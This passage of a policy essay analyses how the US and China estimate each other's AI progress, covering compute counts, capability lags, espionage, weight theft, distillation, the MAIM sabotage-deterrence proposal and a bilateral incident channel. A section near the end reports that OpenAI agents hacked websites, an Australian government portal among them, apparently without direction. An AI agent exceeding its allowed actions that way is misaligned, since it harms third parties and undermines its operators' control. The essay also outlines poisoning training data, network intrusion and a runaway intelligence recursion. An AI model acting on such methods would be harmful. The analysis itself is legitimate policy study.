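| From computing to training | How much of the site trains models | Anything from none to all |
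| From training to capability | How efficient the methods are | A factor of 1 to 50 for each year |

The last step matters most for a country that is short of chips, because its engineers have the strongest reason to economise. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that China could gain an advantage by using openly available models in its factories and collecting the data, which takes much less computing than training a leading model. Counting training sites would not reveal this advantage.

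### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Counting chips instead of buildings avoids some of these steps. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares separate estimates by its two writers. One added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing Chinese users and companies needed, and got 2.8 million.

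The agreement offers limited reassurance because the second estimate depends on an uncertain assumption. The second writer calculated a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then scaled this up by assuming that 20 per cent of China's chips were working at any moment. The plausible range was 10 to 30 per cent, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate of 4.6 million by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

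Some of this computing is outside China. In November 2026 ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their computing abroad. ChinaTalk's April estimate, made before it built a new model, was more than a third. About 94 per cent of the foreign capacity that Epoch's analysts link to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese companies can rent chips there under ordinary contracts, whereas Khrushchev had to ship missiles to Cuba in secret to base them within range of American cities.

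Released models may also reveal something about the chips used to train them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that the developers of six leading Chinese models trained them on a type of Nvidia chip that they could only have rented or smuggled.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing. It treats data centres that will not identify their customers as possible violators. Officials enforcing this would learn who rents what, which satellite pictures cannot show. But the rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, so officials would still have to find out how customers were using the chips. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the department will enforce the rule.

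### What released models show

Governments hardly need spies to judge a model that a company has released. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test them. The most capable American models are available only through their developers' own services, although the United States was the more open side in the Cold War.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. Professed surprise is weak evidence of what the agencies' secret estimates contained. But R1's developers credited better algorithms, among other things, which a count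 of chips would not have revealed.

That spring the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and catching up. The US government then began publishing its own tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI has since tested several, and in November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones.

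The figures for 2026 are more exact. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. In cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it matched an American model released in February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covered only cyber skills and found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests, finds an average lag of seven months.

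| Who estimated | Models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, spring 2025 | Chinese models in general | 3–6 months, and shrinking |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models over time | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

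These estimates mostly differ by a factor of two or three, whereas the missile projections for mid-1961 were 35 to 50 times too high. Testers can examine an AI model directly, which nobody could do with a missile. The overall lag does not seem to have shrunk, contrary to Recorded Future's expectation, although the cyber lag has. The Institute for Progress put the overall lag at about 6.5 months, even though it estimated that the United States had 16 times as much computing power for training. An analyst who had only the computing figures would probably have expected a much longer lag.

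The result still depends on the test. Z.ai claimed that the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two models from the American company Anthropic. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote so that no developer could have trained a model on the answers, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. The gap on a public programming test was only 12 points, and GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher on a school mathematics competition. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates Chinese and Western models as at parity, but it compares whole industries layer by layer, not which model solves harder tasks.

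The estimates also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out a month after GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Chinese officials have a harder task. They can question American models through the developers' services, but safeguards on the public versions block some requests. CAISI had versions of the American models with many of those safeguards switched off. A Chinese tester without such access might underestimate what an American model can do. Chinese leaders may also disagree about what the results mean. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that more influential people in China than in the United States seem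 to doubt that the current kind of model will lead to AI far beyond human ability.

All these tests compare only models that companies have released. If an American company finishes a model in January but doesn't release it until July, a comparison of release dates understates its lead by six months.

### Methods, staff and unreleased models

A government that wants to know about unreleased models has to look for indirect signs or get inside the company. One possible sign is that researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the two countries were working on a bomb. He was right, but he could not tell how far the work had got. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a government could infer even less from their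 silence.

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that even then some senior American officials refused to believe the evidence, and that nothing similar is likely to reveal the first AI system to surpass humans in every field. A company could pass an important threshold without any visible change to its data centre.

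### Access that also copies

Photographing a missile silo did not give the Americans the missile. In an AI company, the test results that show how capable a model is may sit on the same network as the model's weights, so a spy who reaches the results might also be able to steal the model.

| Access | What the spy learns | What he could take |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Power and stage of construction | Nothing |
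| Chip sales and customer records | How much computing, and who uses it | Nothing |
| Questions to a released model | What the public version can do | Answers that can help train another model |
| An employee's reports | Test results, plans and methods | Methods |
| The company's servers | Nearly everything | Weights, software and methods |

A government that only wanted to monitor its rival would do best with an employee inside the rival's AI company who reported test results and did nothing else. But a company that caught him could not be sure his orders were so limited, just as Soviet generals could not tell whether the Americans had photographed a base to count its weapons or to plan an attack on it. AI Frontiers notes that any spying good enough to monitor a rival's progress might also help the spies' own country overtake that rival.

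Soviet spies on the atomic bomb project gave Moscow information it could use both to estimate the American stockpile and to build a bomb of its own. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also reported how much bomb material the Americans were producing. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design. Emery-Xu and colleagues think spying saved the Soviets a year or two, which is in line with most estimates. The Soviets still needed four years after Fuchs's report to build their bomb, because they had to find uranium and build the reactors that turned it into plutonium.

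Stolen weights would be useful much sooner. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers and published the results about three weeks after the model's release. A country that stole weights could move as fast, and stealing the newest American model might close a lag of six to eight months at once. It would still need chips, much as the Soviets needed plutonium. ChinaTalk stresses that running even a stolen model for many users takes a lot of computing, and Delaney concedes that a shortage of chips might keep China from competing even with the same models. The weights also don't include the training data or methods, so the country might match its rival's current model without knowing how to build the next one. But Delaney's larger point is that a country that could keep stealing weights might never fall far behind.

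The best-known cases of 2025–26 involve models' answers rather than their weights. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan says that Anthropic attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented similar ones, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. The American companies also have an interest in the dispute. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close by evading export controls and by distillation, and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments stop both. Like the Air Force's bomber estimates, this argument supports the policy its proponents want, though it may still be right.

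*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closed roughly half of that lead. The estimate depends on an assumption about how much extra compute improves a model, and some of the catch-up attributed to distillation could come from more efficient Chinese methods.

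Chan accepts that distillation is serious but says it can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Methods also spread without theft. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, several other companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing. So if a Chinese company matches an American model within half a year, American officials cannot tell from the speed alone whether the company stole the weights, distilled the model's answers or did the work itself.

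## Whether espionage could keep AI rivals stable

During the Cold War, American presidents used intelligence mainly to decide which weapons to build. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to use it to decide which AI projects to sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that the great powers can already disable each other's AI projects, and that this threat will deter any of them from trying to dominate the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker could expect to be destroyed in return.

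### How the threat would work

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled it might invent weapons that could find every submarine or stop every missile, and so escape nuclear retaliation. If the state lost control of it, every country would be in danger. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang raised the fear of losing control again in a November 2026 essay. Either outcome gives rivals a reason to stop the project, and they cannot safely wait to find out which one they face.

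Above all, the three want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A lead of a few months could then become too large for anyone to close.

The paper sets out a ladder of increasingly severe actions. The first two columns of the table below follow the paper, and the third is an inference from what each action would require.

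| Step | What the attacker does | What spies would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and gets into their devices and buildings | Whether a rival is attempting a recursion, and where |
| Covert sabotage | Spoils training data or weights, or makes chips fail more often | Which training run matters, and an insider or a way into its systems |
| Overt cyberattack | Deletes code or shuts down cooling and power | How the site's equipment works |
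| Physical attack | Bombs the data centre or its power plant | Its location, and whether it also serves the public |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens other assets | What the rival's leaders most want to protect |

The three think the lower steps are easy, because a government could spy on most AI companies with just an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A government that began a bid for dominance would therefore have to expect a rival to disable the project.

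In this scheme, espionage could also prevent needless attacks by helping a rival tell dangerous projects from the many data centres that only answer ordinary users' requests. The three want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they need not rely on espionage alone. They suggest that AI systems could one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it kept to agreed limits. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. But Soviet leaders rejected a similar proposal from Eisenhower in 1955, and governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that rivals would accept inspectors at the height of a race.

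### Objections and replies

Several critics say that the threat cannot deter because nobody has defined what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion is a clear enough trigger and that a threat can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

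One weakness of the comparison is that blacking out the American power grid is obvious to everyone, whereas a company that hands more and more research to its AI systems might move from assisted to fully autonomous work with no clear crossing point. Spies would have to judge how much the remaining human researchers still contributed. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might also be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits if they had inspections.

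Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers is mainly about what spies could miss or misread. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotage it. They might also overlook a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Arnold fears a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack once it nears superintelligence, and so attacks first.

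Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but blame them on the race itself, arguing that governments would spy, misjudge and consider sabotage even if nobody had written about MAIM. This is fair, but MAIM is advice as well as description. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to improve their ability to disable AI projects through cyberattacks so that they need not resort to bombs. A government that followed this advice could also do more damage at short notice if it acted on a mistake.

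Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja report from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat gives it too little reason to stop. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and sabotage would succeed nine times in ten. A state that gives up gets nothing, while one that carries on gets 10 on average, so it should carry on unless the attempt brings losses greater than 10. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect answer that the losses would be greater, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and face harsher measures at each step. That is plausible if protection is as expensive as they say. But a state that suspects a rival will carry on in secret has more reason to continue, because giving up could then mean losing everything. Deterrence would therefore depend on how well each side could see that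 the other had stopped.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that each side in a nuclear standoff can retaliate reliably and knows who attacked it, but that neither may be true of AI sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works through prevention rather than retaliation, so sabotage can stop a project even if no one learns who was responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make their readiness to sabotage widely known so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also value cyberattacks that leave few traces, because training runs are unpredictable and a spoiled one can pass for bad luck. Such an attack can ruin a project, but its owner won't take it as a warning to stop. A company that knows its rivals work this way may also suspect sabotage whenever a run fails.

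### Gaps that fear fills

In 1960 the US Air Force argued that the Soviet Union might have missiles anywhere the U-2 had not photographed. Unreleased models and the methods behind them leave similar gaps in intelligence about AI rivals today. But tests of released models give officials a fairly good idea of what a rival's companies could do several months ago.

A single secret project is harder to rule out than a large missile force. Searching half the ground was enough in 1961 because ten bases were very unlikely to all be in the other half, but one laboratory easily could be. If an intelligence service thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project, and searches half the places where it could be without finding it, it should still put the chance at about 5 per cent. If it had been looking for ten separate sites, the same search would have cut the chance to about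 1 in 9,000.

Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force because looking strong was useful to him. Under MAIM, a leading state has a reason to play down its progress instead, because a project that looks close to success invites sabotage. Arnold expects governments to spread false information for this purpose, and a rival that knew this could dismiss reassuring reports as disinformation. The chief executives of American AI companies, however, talk openly about what AI-led research could do. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A Chinese analyst would have to decide how much of this to believe, much as CIA analysts had to with Khrushchev's claim of mass production.

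A mistake would also have quicker consequences under MAIM. The American government answered the missile gap mostly with plans for more missiles, which took years to build and left time for better photographs. A false alarm under MAIM could lead to an attack on a rival's data centre, which no later estimate could undo. Correcting an estimate can be slow, and analysts took 16 months after the first U-2 flights to withdraw their forecast of 800 Soviet bombers.

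### What a lagging state does

In a 1961 speech, Gilpatric let Khrushchev know that the Americans knew his ICBM force was weak. Nobody could expose China's AI industry in the same way, because its companies already release many of their best models for anyone to test. On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading and China was second. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) also quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins". SI, for "super intelligence", is his name for AI.

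The lagging side still has to decide what to do about its weakness. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba as a cheap substitute for ICBMs. A state behind in AI could steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its next model. Hendrycks and colleagues count on the option of sabotage to keep such a state calm. If Chinese leaders believe they could stop an American bid for dominance, they can tolerate being second, as Soviet leaders could better tolerate American superiority once their own missiles were likely to survive an attack.

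That calm could disappear if the leader's defences improved. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. MAIM's security advice is therefore awkward, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid fortifying their largest projects but also to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. A company that keeps out skilled criminals will also make spying harder for foreign intelligence services, and it would have no reason to give them a way in.

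American policy since the autumn also resembles the Gilpatric speech, which announced the American lead together with plans to extend it. In November 2026 Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, only days after Washington had tightened China's access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But a visible lead may also make agreement easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks on AI.

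### An intruder in the network

A reconnaissance satellite could photograph a missile base but could not damage it. Someone who breaks into an AI company's network can both spy and sabotage. An intruder might get in through a software flaw or a stolen password, give himself administrator rights, and hide a program that lets him return. He can then copy test results, copy the model's weights, or corrupt its training data. An engineer who finds the hidden program may be unable to tell whether its owner wanted to watch the project or wreck it, because copying files and corrupting data could begin with the same steps. Even if the intruder has only read files so far, he could return with orders to do damage.

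Photographs of Soviet bases were similarly ambiguous, but an attacker still needed missiles to use them, and Moscow could learn how many the Americans had. Cyberattacks that a rival has prepared but not used are much harder to count. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage on the lowest step of their escalation ladder and theft of weights on the next, beside covert sabotage. An intruder on a real network could move from espionage to theft or sabotage within minutes.

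Some intrusions are more clearly limited to spying than others. A spy who reads a researcher's phone can learn about plans and test results, but the phone alone would not let him alter a model on the company's servers, though he might find a password on it. A government that only wanted to watch could stay out of the machines that train models, but it would have trouble proving that it had, since it would first have to admit to spying.

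If governments expect some spying, they may react less strongly when they find it. Arnold points out that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying, although botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. Moscow also came to tolerate satellites, but those could do no damage. Governments may be less tolerant of intruders in their AI companies, but this is an inference from how networks work, since there is no long record of such incidents to compare with the U-2 flights.

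### Agents that nobody sent

A government that finds an intruder may now also have to consider that an AI agent, a program that carries out online tasks on its own, chose the target without a person's direction. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The newspaper treats this as a case of agents out of control, not an attack the company intended.

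Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, described a worse case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November. If such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. He inferred this possible danger from the OpenAI incidents, and no such case has been reported between the two countries.

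The mistake could arise much as it did in 1983, when a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace after an American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying nearby. A stray AI agent could enter a Chinese ministry's network while American spies were at work there. Investigators who found both might not believe that the agent's entry was accidental. The American government would also have to convince people who remember its false claim in 1960 that a downed spy plane was a stray weather aircraft.

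If governments came to accept that AI agents sometimes break into networks by accident, an intelligence service could carry out an intrusion and blame it on an agent. The agent's developer could try to disprove this with records of the instructions it gave the agent and the steps the agent took. But these records might reveal how the company's systems work, and a suspicious government could say the company had forged them.

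### Warning signs and the reward for alarm

An agency ordered to watch for a recursion would need a list of signs, as the KGB did for Operation RYAN. The list might include large chip purchases, a fall in published research, tighter security and staff cancelling their holidays. All of these could also precede an ordinary product launch, but analysts would still have much the same incentive to report them as the KGB's officers had.

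Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence officers need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and cyber commands little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job. They offer this as evidence that governments will take the danger seriously. It is also a reason to expect false alarms, because an agency that has prepared an attack may have a stake in the threat that justified it, as the US Air Force had in the Soviet bomber threat.

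Even a small error rate would matter over time. Suppose two governments each have a 5 per cent chance every year of mistaking ordinary work for a recursion and sabotaging it. The chance of at least one wrongful attack within five years would be about 40 per cent. If better methods cut each government's annual chance to 2.5 per cent, the five-year chance would still be about 22 per cent.

An agency watching a rival's AI could avoid some of RYAN's mistakes. The KGB gave little weight to reassuring evidence, but this agency could look for it by testing each new model the rival released. If Chinese models kept trailing American ones by about the same number of months, that would be some evidence that no Chinese company had achieved a recursion, though a company might not release the results of one. Analysts would also probably have more time to argue than Soviet leaders expected to have. If a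 recursion takes months, they could seek other explanations and record their dissents before leaders had to act.

On the other hand, leaders who responded to a weak warning with minor sabotage could create more warnings. The sabotaged company might tighten its security, move its work to a hidden site and stop publishing, and the rival government would be watching for all of these signs. RYAN's vicious circle ran between Moscow and its own stations abroad, but this one would run between two governments that were both taking action.

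The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted analysts to weigh the harm of wrongly rejecting each explanation. That advice favoured caution in the 1983 case, but its implications are less clear under MAIM. A government that wrongly dismisses signs of a rival's intelligence recursion may lose its independence, while one that acts on a false warning will have attacked another great power.

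### The US–China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss one part of this problem: how to warn each other about AI accidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

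At the end of that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The dialogue was to cover risks and benefits, and the two sides were to meet again in November.

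By early December, the known results were modest. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a November speech in which Bessent described the channel as still being set up, so that either country could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's summary of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen that month included a promise of more cooperation on AI. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan, reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it went ahead or what it achieved.

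Bessent also told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The channel's usefulness will depend partly on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would qualify, and who would sit at each end of the channel. It would help most with a runaway agent, because the government whose company had lost control would want to explain quickly and would have little to hide. It would help least with stolen weights, since the government responsible would probably deny the theft. In 1960 a direct line to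 Moscow would not have helped Eisenhower while his officials were still claiming that the U-2 was a weather aircraft.

Military officers have separate contacts. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but that progress on an agreement to prevent accidents was slow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days of the report. The AI dialogue has so far run alongside the trade talks under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. In a crisis, someone would have to get a reliable answer from an AI company and an intelligence agency before the other side acted.

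The September announcement gave neither government a way to check the other's most advanced projects, so both still have to rely on espionage for that. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to hide their missile launchers from each other's satellites. A similar promise about AI would be much harder to write, because a company that stopped obstructing foreign hackers would also expose its models to theft and sabotage.
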